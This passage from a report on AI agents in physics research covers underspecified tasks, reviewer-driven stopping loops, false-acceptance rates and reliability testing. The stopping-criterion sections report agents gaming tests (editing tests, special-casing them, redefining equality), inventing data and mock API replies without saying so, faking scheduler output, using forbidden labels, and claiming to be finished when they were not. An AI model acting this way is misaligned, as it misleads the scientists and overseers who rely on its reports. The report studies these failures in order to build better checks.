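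The framework defines three levels of context for this calculation. At the lowest level, the agent gets the theory, the experimental numbers and a list of the files it must produce. The middle level adds the rates and energies at which other particles produce the new particle, and the highest level adds a simulated sample of those other particles. The goal and the grading stay the same, so running all three would measure how much each addition helps. Menzo and colleagues used only the lowest level in their experiments and varied the tools instead.

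The test covered four systems, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. Each system did the calculation five times with its ordinary coding tools and five times with six additional physics tools and a written guide to the simulation software. With the extra tools and guide, all 20 runs scored at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3 of 20 without them. The predicted numbers of decays in the runs with this extra help were typically within 2 to 5 per cent of the reference. Without it, the typical error ranged from 30 per cent to a factor of nine, depending on the system.

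The tools made the results more consistent, but some results were wrong in every run. For the lightest particle in the results table, the reference calculation puts the lower limit of the coupling at 8.6 millionths. With the tools, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 gave 10.6 or 10.7 millionths in every run, more than 20 per cent too high. Comparing the runs with each other would not have revealed this error. Menzo and colleagues also acknowledge that the physics tools and the reference calculation share some code history, so the high scores may partly reflect shared conventions.

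Some agents don't use the tools they are given unless told to. In preliminary runs, the GPT models in Codex did not use the physics tools until the team added a short instruction to prefer them where they applied. The Claude models used the tools without this instruction.

In a second experiment, the agents derived formulas and numerical values for eight kinds of particle decay, with ten runs of each. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got everything right in 6 of 80 runs with ordinary tools and in 63 of 80 with a physics package and instructions to use it. GPT-5.5 got everything right in all 80 runs with ordinary tools alone. For a task like this, a laboratory could either prepare tools for a cheap model or pay for a better one.

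### What happens when something is missing

Most real descriptions have gaps that their writers can't easily see. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, so their omissions aren't random. The revisions to the fly experiment's descriptions fit this pattern.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such gaps. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting access permissions and transcribing audio. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the information about inputs or the rules were vague or missing. Five models, each in four scaffolds, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the original task without breaking any of its original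 rules.

| Gap in the description | Completed the task (%) | Completed it within the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| Vague goal | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| Vague inputs | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| Missing inputs | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| Vague rules | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Missing rules | 77.5 | 0.0 |

A missing goal or input usually leads to a visible failure. Missing information about inputs also raised the average amount of text the models processed by about 60 per cent, probably because the agents had to search through possible sources. When the rules were missing, agents finished as often as before but broke a rule every time. That result partly reflects the test's design, since the environment contained forbidden tools and an agent can't obey a rule it hasn't been given. But scientific work has many such rules. The open version of the LHC task, for instance, forbade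 the agent to train on the labels, and without that line, training on them would have been an easy way to reach the target.

Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state permitted actions and data access first, then the required result, then the inputs. Names should also be exact. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that maintain servers and software, found that ambiguous descriptions of the target were the main reason agents acted on the wrong one. None of these tasks was scientific research, and agents in AM-Bench had only five minutes per task. The percentages won't carry over to a day-long analysis, but the difference between visible and invisible failures probably will.

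### Whether agents ask

An agent that notices a gap in the task description could ask about it. In AM-Bench, agents in three of the four scaffolds asked a question in only about one in ten runs with incomplete descriptions, and agents in the fourth, NullClaw, asked in about one in four. Nobody answered, but Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the complete description. Estimated success rose by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only about 3 where the rules were vague or missing, because agents seldom asked about rules.

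In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted important details from tasks that agents could normally do and gave the agents a tool for getting answers from a simulated user. Given complete descriptions of one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every task at least once in three tries. With details missing, it did so on 47 per cent of the tasks, and on 78 per cent when it could also question the simulated user. The team deliberately included many gaps that made agents fail, so ordinary omissions would probably do less damage.

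The models differed widely in how often they asked questions. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 per cent of runs, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The wording of the instructions mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs after reading that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, but only 124 after reading that the user was very busy. Companies can also train agents to ask, and the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions in response to 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. All these models predate the current generation, so current models may ask at different rates.

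The two larger studies seem to conflict on whether vague information does more harm than missing information. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than not mentioning a file at all, because the agent confidently picked one, whereas a complete gap was easier to notice. In AM-Bench, missing information did more harm. The difference may depend on whether anyone answers the agent's questions. When Huang and colleagues estimated the effect with answers included, a missing goal became less harmful than a vague one, though missing inputs and rules were still worse than vague ones.

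In an unattended run, a question either stops the work or goes unanswered. It makes sense to have the agent read the description and the files beforehand and list what it would need to know. For gaps that appear later, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that search and summarise literature, usefully distinguishes agents that state an assumption before proceeding from agents that show no sign of having noticed the gap. A scientist can require the agent to output a file of its assumptions. If the agent had to guess the units of a column, she can then find the guess without reading the code, provided the agent realised it was guessing.

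## Setting the stopping criterion and checking it

SciFi repeats a task until a reviewer agrees that the result meets the stopping criterion, or until it reaches a limit on time or spending. Liu and Gonski call this a "do-until" mechanism. The reviewer therefore decides which results reach the scientist, and if it overlooks part of the criterion, a wrong result can pass.

### How the loop works

Each round has three steps, each carried out by a separate agent. A pre-scan agent reads the task description and any notes from earlier rounds, divides the work into subtasks and chooses a model. A work agent then writes and runs code until it claims to have finished or reaches its limit. Finally, a review agent that took no part in the work compares the result with the criterion. If the review agent approves the result, the task ends. Otherwise, it writes notes for the next pre-scan agent on what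 went wrong and how to fix it. Only files on disk carry over between rounds.

The notes helped in the guided version of the LHC Olympics search. By default, SciFi stops any command after 30 seconds. This limit kept killing the training script, and the work agent used up its iterations without fixing the problem. The reviewer identified the time limit as the cause. In the second round, the work agent raised the limit and the training finished.

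Without hard limits, an agent with an impossible task would go on forever. In the firmware debugging task, the work agent had a limit of 30 iterations per round. Reaching that limit only starts a new round, but further limits on time and cost end the whole run.

The agent can't edit the task description, and ordinary code rather than a model extracts the stopping criterion from it. Otherwise, an agent that had failed for an hour could lower the required score from 0.78 to 0.5 and finish. It might have a plausible reason, since agents routinely repair faulty files that block their work. These safeguards only keep the wording of the criterion from being changed, so the reviewer still has to judge whether the result satisfies it.

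### Firmware debugging: a program decides

Liu and Gonski planted five bugs in the firmware wrapper that feeds data to the drift chamber's neural network. For example, one bug set the width of each intermediate result to 80 bits instead of 90, and another reversed the direction in which the stored results shift. A fixed test bench simulated the design and compared its output with known answers, once with continuous data and once with random pauses. The run could end only when the design passed both tests.

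In the first round, the compiler flagged the width error, and the agent fixed four of the five bugs. The tests still failed, and the agent ran out of iterations in that round and the next. In the third round, it mistook one of its correct fixes for the remaining bug and undid it. It found the reversed shift in the fourth round, and both modes passed. According to the log, the agent used 118 iterations in about 14 minutes. The figure in the paper's text is fewer than 30, which fits only the last round.

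After the first round, the code compiled and most of the bugs were gone, so a reviewer who only read it might well have approved it. It failed the test bench because its numbers were wrong, and code with the same errors would still have failed on the hundredth attempt.

Even this criterion has the same loophole as the Gaussian fit, since an agent could type the required words, "PASSED: All", into the two log files itself. It would be safer for the reviewer to rerun the test script from a copy that the agent can't change.

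### The calorimeter reproduction: a model decides

A calorimeter measures a particle's energy by stopping it and recording the shower of secondary particles it produces. Detailed simulations of these showers are slow, so Liu and other physicists developed Calo-VQ, a neural network that generates them quickly. The agent had to download the published code and the trained network, generate 1,000 showers and plot them against a detailed simulation.

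The stopping criterion required a file of 1,000 showers with the right dimensions, a comparison file larger than 1 GB, a plot larger than 50 KB, and generation through SLURM, a job scheduler used on many shared clusters.

SLURM never worked because its submission command needed a newer system library than the agent's container had, so the agent generated the showers directly. In the second round, the agent twice claimed to have finished, and the reviewer rejected the result both times because the job had not gone through SLURM. The agent then tried more repairs and simulated the output of the submission command. In the third round, submission failed again, and the agent accepted this as a constraint of the system and redrew the plot. The reviewer passed the run because the data files were correct and the plot existed. The run took 69 iterations and under 16 minutes, and Liu and Gonski describe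 it as a success.

The reviewer had enforced the SLURM requirement twice, so it evidently understood it. The job submission did not improve between the second rejection and the approval. The notes from earlier rounds may have made the problem look unfixable and the reviewer more lenient, but the log doesn't record a reason. This run shows that a model reviewer can waive a written requirement even after enforcing it, but one run can't show how often this happens. A program that searched the scheduler's records for the job would have given the same result all three times.

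A physicist might have waived the requirement too, because the showers don't depend on how the job started, but she would have known she was waiving it. Anyone who sees only the "pass" and doesn't read the log can't tell that the requirement was waived, and the next requirement a reviewer drops may matter to the physics.

A larger gap is that the criterion doesn't compare the generated showers with the detailed simulation or the published results, so a plot of two wildly different curves would have passed. This makes it looser than even the tolerances of the Gaussian fit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, distinguishes between code that passes a test and code that reproduces the claimed scientific result. The calorimeter run passed most of a test that checked for files, and a person would still have to look at the plot to judge whether the run reproduced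 the result.

### The fabricated LHC Olympics result

In the open version of the LHC Olympics search, the reviewer caught a more serious violation. After the reviewer rejected its first method, the agent used the forbidden true labels to produce a result called "Truth_CWoLa". The reviewer rejected this as well, and the logged AUC on the real data was only 0.198.

As a side effect of the rejection, the agent never tried CWoLa again in this run, although the method itself was legitimate. A note that distinguished the method from the cheating might have prevented this.

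Gemma 4 was both the agent and the reviewer in this run and in the calorimeter run, so a difference between models can't explain why one violation got through. The reviewer of the LHC result had a number that contradicted the agent's claim, while the calorimeter reviewer had to keep insisting on a requirement that the agent could not meet.

| Checker | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Anything its author did not turn into a test | A plot of the wrong showers that is larger than 50 KB |
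| Second model | Requirements that it excuses, and errors that it shares with the working model | The job that never ran through SLURM |
| Person | Anything outside the files she opens, and errors in her own understanding | The bugs in the fly experiment's reference solutions |

### How often an accepted result is wrong

Suppose each round produces a correct result with probability *p*. The checker accepts correct results at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*. In any round, the loop ends with a correct result with probability *pt* and with a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Otherwise another round begins with the same chances. Rejected rounds therefore don't change the ratio between the two endings, and the probability that an accepted result is wrong is

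P(wrong | accepted) = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table uses *t* = 0.95.

| Chance of a correct result per round (p) | Wrong among accepted, f = 0.1 | Wrong among accepted, f = 0.01 | Average rounds until acceptance, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.6% | 0.3% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 4.0% | 3.7 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 17% | 7.0 |

So a checker that is adequate for an easy task is unsafe for a hard one. If *p* is zero, every accepted result is wrong, and with *f* = 0.1 the loop will still accept one after ten rounds on average. The calorimeter run was probably such a case for the SLURM requirement. A scientist rarely knows *p* in advance, but a run that needed many rounds suggests that *p* is low. Its result deserves a closer look unless a strict program checked it.

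Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same point about programs that retry until they pass a set of tests. More attempts can't make a wrong solution less likely to pass an imperfect test, so the tests limit accuracy however much computing time is available. When the researchers counted the harm from accepting wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

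Lowering *f* helps far more than raising *t*, which mostly saves rounds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring *f* on the agent's actual errors, because a checker's overall accuracy can be high even when *f* is high. If 90 per cent of results are correct, a checker that accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones is still right about 90 per cent of the time.

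The formula assumes that *p*, *t* and *f* stay constant and that rounds are independent. The memory file is meant to break this assumption by providing useful notes that raise *p* from round to round. But if the notes don't address the real obstacle, the agent can fail in the same way every time.

The false-acceptance rate *f* can also rise during a run, because the agent learns from each rejection what the checker tests for. It also depends on the model doing the work. On two common sets of coding tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found that incorrect programs were more likely to be accepted when they came from weaker models. Low *p* and high *f* therefore tend to occur together, so the lower rows of the table are probably too optimistic.

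When one model reviews another, the two may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three leading models from different companies, each 91 to 93 per cent accurate. Two judges that each err on 8 per cent of cases would both be wrong on 0.6 per cent of cases if their errors were independent, but on nearly 5 per cent with that correlation. The 2026 paper also found that errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same one, so using a reviewer from another company may not help much.

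Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5 per cent of items. These experiments used general judging tasks, not scientific results, but nothing about a physics analysis makes shared errors less likely.

### How often agents satisfy a test without doing the task

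A fixed test bench has a low *f* only if the agent can't get around it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. It told agents to follow the specification and to stop if a test was faulty, so they could pass only by cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of real software repair tasks in which one expected test value was wrong, and 54 per cent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

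Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on the original tasks and stopped the agents from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. Averaged over the models, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the success rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

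These rates come from tasks that could not be passed without cheating, so cheating should be rarer on ordinary work, and the models are a year old. But *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that all three commercial coding agents it examined gamed tests on problems with clear specifications. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less often, although they may cheat on harder problems instead.

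*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) found similar evidence in scientific tasks. It tested seven models on 33 tasks that no one could complete honestly, such as writing a report on sensor data from a file with column headings but no rows. Human graders found misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6 per cent), and either misconduct or unsound methods in 34.2 per cent. In the empty-file task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed to have loaded 2,400 rows and then wrote a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist.

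Another task required a call to an outside AI service, but the agents had no key for it. Six of the seven models substituted a mock call. Qwen 3.5 invented a complete reply, with a plausible message number, and analysed it without disclosing that it was invented. SciFi did much the same when it simulated SLURM output.

*PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, describes agents that write plausible simulation code, run into errors or slow convergence, and end up with files that have the right format but contain invented data. In one case, the plotting scripts skipped the simulation and drew curves from a formula with fixed constants. The instructions had forbidden this, but agents drifted away from them during long runs.

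A laboratory can look for such shortcuts by keeping some of its checks hidden from the agent. *SpecBench* (2026) measures gaming in software tasks as the difference between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a solution can fail hidden tests without any cheating, so a difference is only a reason to investigate. For a simulation, the hidden check might use a parameter setting that has a known answer but isn't mentioned in the task description.

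### How accurate model reviewers are

On narrow questions, model reviewers mostly agree with people. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a human audit of 272 automated verdicts on a brain-imaging system confirmed 96 per cent. The other 11 differed only slightly in severity from the human judgement. For *D3-Gym* (2026), an author checked GPT-5.2's verdicts on 52 outputs of data-analysis tasks. The model had rejected 13 per cent of the good outputs and accepted none of the bad ones.

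That second result offers limited reassurance, because the reported figures imply only about 21 bad outputs. A reviewer that wrongly accepted 10 per cent of bad outputs would still catch all 21 about one time in nine.

Human verdicts also vary. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts regrade a sample of its model judges' decisions. The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, so replacing a model reviewer with another expert would still leave some disagreement.

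Finding an unknown fault in a finished study is harder. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested a Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewer on AI-generated research projects, half of which had a methodological fault, such as test data leaking into training. Given only the finished paper, the reviewer found 47 per cent of the faults but flagged 44 per cent of the sound projects, which is close to guessing. Given the code and logs as well, it found 78 per cent of the faults and flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects.

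Access to the code and logs reduced *f* from 0.53 to 0.22 and raised *t* from 0.56 to 0.70. If half of all results are faulty, about 49 per cent of the accepted ones would be faulty with the paper alone, and 24 per cent with the code and logs as well. That is a large improvement, but 24 per cent is still too high for unattended work.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a similar test with newer models. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and compared twelve AI reviewers. The best found 70.6 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1 per cent in machine learning. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9 per cent. How many errors a second model catches can therefore depend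 heavily on which model it is.

The instructions mattered as much as the model. When Claude Code was asked only for a referee report, it found 28.8 per cent of the astrophysics errors and wrote no scripts, although it could run code. With detailed checking instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0 per cent of the errors, including 91 per cent of the numerical ones. It still never downloaded a cited paper, although it had access. Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, SKEPTHICAL, has to read the cited papers, and it found 46.7 per cent of the false citations in astrophysics, compared with 26.7 per cent for Claude Code. Requiring a reviewer to read the cited papers gave no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew that literature better.

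False alarms were fairly rare overall, but many of the mathematical objections were wrong. The judges dismissed 30 per cent of the mathematical objections to unaltered astrophysics papers and 67 per cent of those to unaltered machine learning papers, excluding objections from the two small open reviewers. In an automatic loop, a false objection could lead the agent to change a correct derivation. Other models judged most of the reviewers' answers, with a human check on only one paper, so small differences between the systems mean little.

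*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that a model judge adds most when it reads evidence that the worker did not use, which fits these results. For instance, a reviewer of the calorimeter run could have been given the scheduler's job list and required to use a program to recalculate the average shower energy from the data file. Such a reviewer should still be tested on results with known faults, because when Yang and colleagues tried to automate their own grading, the model graders stayed below 85 per cent accuracy even with detailed checklists and full records of the runs.

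### Stopping too early, too late, or honestly

An agent that stops too early usually says that it has finished. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long software projects, found that agents came within five minutes of the time limit in only 12 per cent of failed steps. They reported completion and mentioned no problem in 52 per cent of failed steps and 73 per cent of successful ones. Using these reports as the check would give *t* = 0.73 and *f* = 0.52. For an agent that succeeds half the time, 42 per cent of the accepted results would then be wrong, compared with 50 per cent with no check.

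Some early stops are easier to spot. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research run that ended after four turns and 65 seconds. The agent had written a hypothesis and announced that it was ready for the next instruction, but it had run no code. An external checker would catch this immediately, and a loop like SciFi's would start another round.

An agent that stops too late wastes computing time and can also undo its own correct work. *Termination Lag* (2026) describes coding agents that solve a problem early but keep working, and it cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which later edits destroyed a correct fix. If a program can check the result, the scaffold can run that program after every change and save the first version that passes.

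An agent can also keep attempting a task it can't complete. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes agents that continue after they have enough evidence that an obstacle is permanent from agents that give up on a fault they could have repaired. SciFi's calorimeter agent spent 12 consecutive iterations on the missing library. The firmware run would have looked just as hopeless after three failed rounds, but it succeeded in the fourth. A limit on iterations can't separate the two cases, because it only counts attempts.

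Agents don't reliably act on their own judgement when deciding whether to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models recognised that their search results were useless but kept searching. Telling them when to stop mostly failed, but a rule in the scaffold that counted useless results and ended the search worked. However, if the source recovered late, the rule could end the search just before the recovery.

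SciFi's logs mark a round as passed, failed or exhausted, with no separate label for an agent that gives up honestly. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and OpenAI's o3's rate fell from 49 to 12 per cent. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

Instructions can also push agents the other way. Yang and colleagues repeated their missing-data tasks with and without an instruction that forbade the agent to stop, ask questions or report failure. Agents secretly invented data in 13 of 63 runs with the instruction and 2 of 63 without it. Including runs where agents disclosed the invention, the totals were 36 and 35, so removing the instruction made agents more open about inventing data but hardly changed how often they did it. Many runs contained no invented data, although the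 paper's abstract claims that every model invented data across these tasks.

A task description can therefore list "not possible, for the following reason" as an acceptable ending and ask for the evidence. In the calorimeter run, the agent could then have reported that the files were ready but that job submission needed a newer library. The scientist could have waived the requirement or had someone update the container.

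## Testing an agent with repeated runs

A checker can show that one result is correct, but a laboratory that uses an agent every week also needs to know how likely the next result is to be correct. A single success rate isn't enough to predict this, because an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time might fail the same tasks every time or fail any task occasionally. Testers have to run each task several times to find out which.

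### Two ways to succeed 80 per cent of the time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, usually written pass@k. The chance that every run succeeds is *p*ᵏ, usually written pass^k. With more runs, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, so a paper that reports only one can make the same agent look excellent or poor.

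Outcome consistency measures how far repeated runs end the same way:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent always solves or never solves contributes 1, and a task that it solves half the time contributes 0. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. Dividing by that maximum gives 4p(1 − p), and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

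The two agents described earlier each succeed 80 per cent of the time on ten routine analyses. The steady agent always completes the same eight, while the erratic agent completes each of the ten with probability 0.8.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
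| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The steady agent is easier to use because a scientist can find the two analyses it can't do by testing it on versions of all ten with known answers. She can then do those two herself or rewrite their descriptions, whereas she has to check everything the erratic agent produces.

The erratic agent has the advantage if checking results takes little effort and is accurate. A researcher could then rerun each failed analysis, and within five attempts the erratic agent would complete practically all ten, while the steady agent would still complete no more than eight. Repeated runs also expose some of the erratic agent's errors without an answer key, since two different values for the same quantity can't both be right, whereas the steady agent may produce the same wrong value every time.

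Consistency is useful only alongside the success rate. An agent that fails every task in every run also scores 1, even if it gives five different wrong answers, because the formula counts only passes and failures.

### Twelve measures on fifteen models

Real agents fall somewhere between these two. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues tested OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code, and the team used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used its airline tasks, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

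The team borrowed its four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and split them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in their outcome, the types of action they use, the order of those actions, and their use of resources such as time and money |
| Robustness | How much of the success rate survives faults in the tools, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
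| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its average success (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The team ran every task five times to measure consistency. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, to zero where the model supported it, but the runs still differed. Even at zero, small rounding differences and server load can change a model's output, and one changed word early in a run can lead the agent to take different steps.

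The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the average of three parts: outcomes, actions and resources. Outcome consistency therefore makes up only one ninth of the overall score. The score excludes safety, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still get a high mark. The team acknowledges that these weights are a choice and recommends looking at the individual measures. For a scientist who cares mainly whether the result is right each time, outcome consistency matters more than the overall score.

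#### What the scores show

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, lists 15 agents with average success rates from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Their outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. One agent succeeds only 27.6 per cent of the time but has a reliability score of 0.76, so that score should not be read as a chance of success.

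The consistency formula in an early version of the paper mistakenly used an estimate of variance that is slightly too large for pass-or-fail data. As a result, any task whose runs disagreed got a negative score, which the program changed to zero. Four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. The range of 30 to 75 per cent that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper*, a blog post about the early version, was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Readers outside the team spotted the mistake, and the published paper uses (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed.

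The corrected formula describes the five observed runs, as the team intended. But a scientist wants to know about the next run, and the score is a little too high for that because five runs can agree by luck. If a task's true consistency is *c*, the average score from *K* independent runs is *c* + (1 − *c*)/*K*. With five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and a coin toss would score 0.2 instead of 0. Correcting for this lowers the leaderboard's range from 0.55–0.87 to about 0.44–0.84.

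Cost also varies between runs. Resource consistency scores of 0.68 to 0.81 mean that resource use typically fluctuates by about 20 to 40 per cent around the mean, so a budget based on one trial run may be much too high or too low.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy, their term for the average success rate. Across models released over 24 months, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The team suspects that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

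The size of the gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability depends partly on the scale. Between the agents with the lowest and highest reliability scores on the leaderboard, the success rate rises from 16.7 to 74.6 per cent, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The failure rate therefore falls by a factor of 3.3, and the shortfall from perfect reliability by a factor of 2.4. Accuracy still improves more, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores because reliability starts high. Most models already recover well from broken tools and changed data formats, which leaves little room for improvement there.

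The blog post also cautions that the choice of measures is subjective. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect the recent trend to continue in a straight line, which would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years. They think that going from 90 to 99 per cent is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about future models that the experiments do not test.

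#### What carries over to a laboratory

Neither benchmark is made up of scientific tasks. The time limits were ten minutes per task on GAIA and five on τ-bench, and the team used one scaffold for each benchmark, neither of them Claude Code or Codex. An agent that runs a simulation for a day has many more chances to make mistakes, but also more chances to notice and fix them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how consistent an agent would be on a particular analysis, but the same method can be used for any task with a checkable result.

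The team had GPT-4o reword the agents' instructions as a hurried person might type them, with abbreviations, fragments and small typos but the same information. Agents kept between 76 and 96 per cent of their original success rate, depending on the model. Some of the losses may have come from rewordings that accidentally changed the meaning, but a laboratory where several people write task descriptions should test agents on more than one person's wording.

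An agent's stated confidence is only of limited help in finding its errors. The team asked each agent for a confidence score after every task. Recent models are better at estimating their average success rate, but not reliably better at identifying which of their answers are wrong. Discrimination, the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence score than a failed one, ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 on the leaderboard, where guessing gives 0.5. The agent with the highest success rate scored 0.54, so a scientist who checked only its least confident results would hardly do better than by checking results at random.

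The team also had to stop agents from finding the answers. On GAIA, the folder that held the agent's input contained a file with the correct answer, and some agents went to websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent asked to reproduce a published figure could also find the answer if it has internet access and the paper's numbers are online. Testers should keep the answer key on a machine that the agent can't reach.

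### What a small test can prove

Suppose an agent passes every run of a test. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *f*:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes 15 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 18 per cent. An agent with that failure rate would still produce 15 clean runs in a row about once in 20 such tests. For more than about 20 clean runs, 3/*n* approximates the bound closely enough, where *n* is the number of runs.

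| Independent runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate may be far lower. But many people trust a tool after about three good runs, and an agent with that record could still fail more often than it succeeds. Even a perfect record on 15 tasks, such as SciFi's 15 task families, would rule out only failure rates above 18 per cent, and only if the tasks were a random sample of the work the agent will do.

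A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 18 to 28 per cent in 15 runs, and from 5 to 8 per cent in 60. Comparing agents takes even more runs. If an agent succeeds in 12 of 15 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is 52 to 96 per cent, so another agent's 14 out of 15 is not a good reason to switch to it.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that acts alone where errors have serious consequences should succeed between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent of the time. Demonstrating 99.9 per cent reliability by testing alone would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999 per cent would take about 300,000. A laboratory whose task takes an hour and costs a few dollars per run might manage 60 runs. For most scientific tasks, then, testing can show that an agent is fairly reliable, but any further confidence has to come from checking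 each result.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, and they easily may not be. Suppose a laboratory tests an agent on three analyses, five times each, and all 15 runs pass. An erratic agent that solves every analysis with probability 0.8 would do this only 3.5 per cent of the time. A steady agent that always solves 80 per cent of analyses and never solves the rest would do it 51 per cent of the time, because repeating an analysis always gives the same result and the test amounts to only three trials.

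How runs should be repeated depends on how the agent will be used. If it will do one analysis again and again on new data, the test should use many datasets with the same task description. If it will do a different task every week, the test should cover many tasks, with a few runs of each to measure consistency. Sixty runs could cover 12 tasks five times each or 60 tasks once each. Running 60 tasks once gives a better estimate of the average success rate, while repeating 12 tasks also shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

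A scientist who keeps revising the task description until the agent succeeds five times in a row will probably get five successes eventually, even if the revisions don't help. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has a 33 per cent chance of succeeding in all five runs. If she tries three equally good descriptions, the chance that the agent succeeds in all five runs with at least one of them is 70 per cent. She can avoid this problem by choosing the number of test runs beforehand and starting them only once the description is final.

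Even a good test goes out of date as companies update their models and as databases and software libraries change. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the test at regular intervals, partly because performance may decline without an error message.

### Why long tasks fail more often

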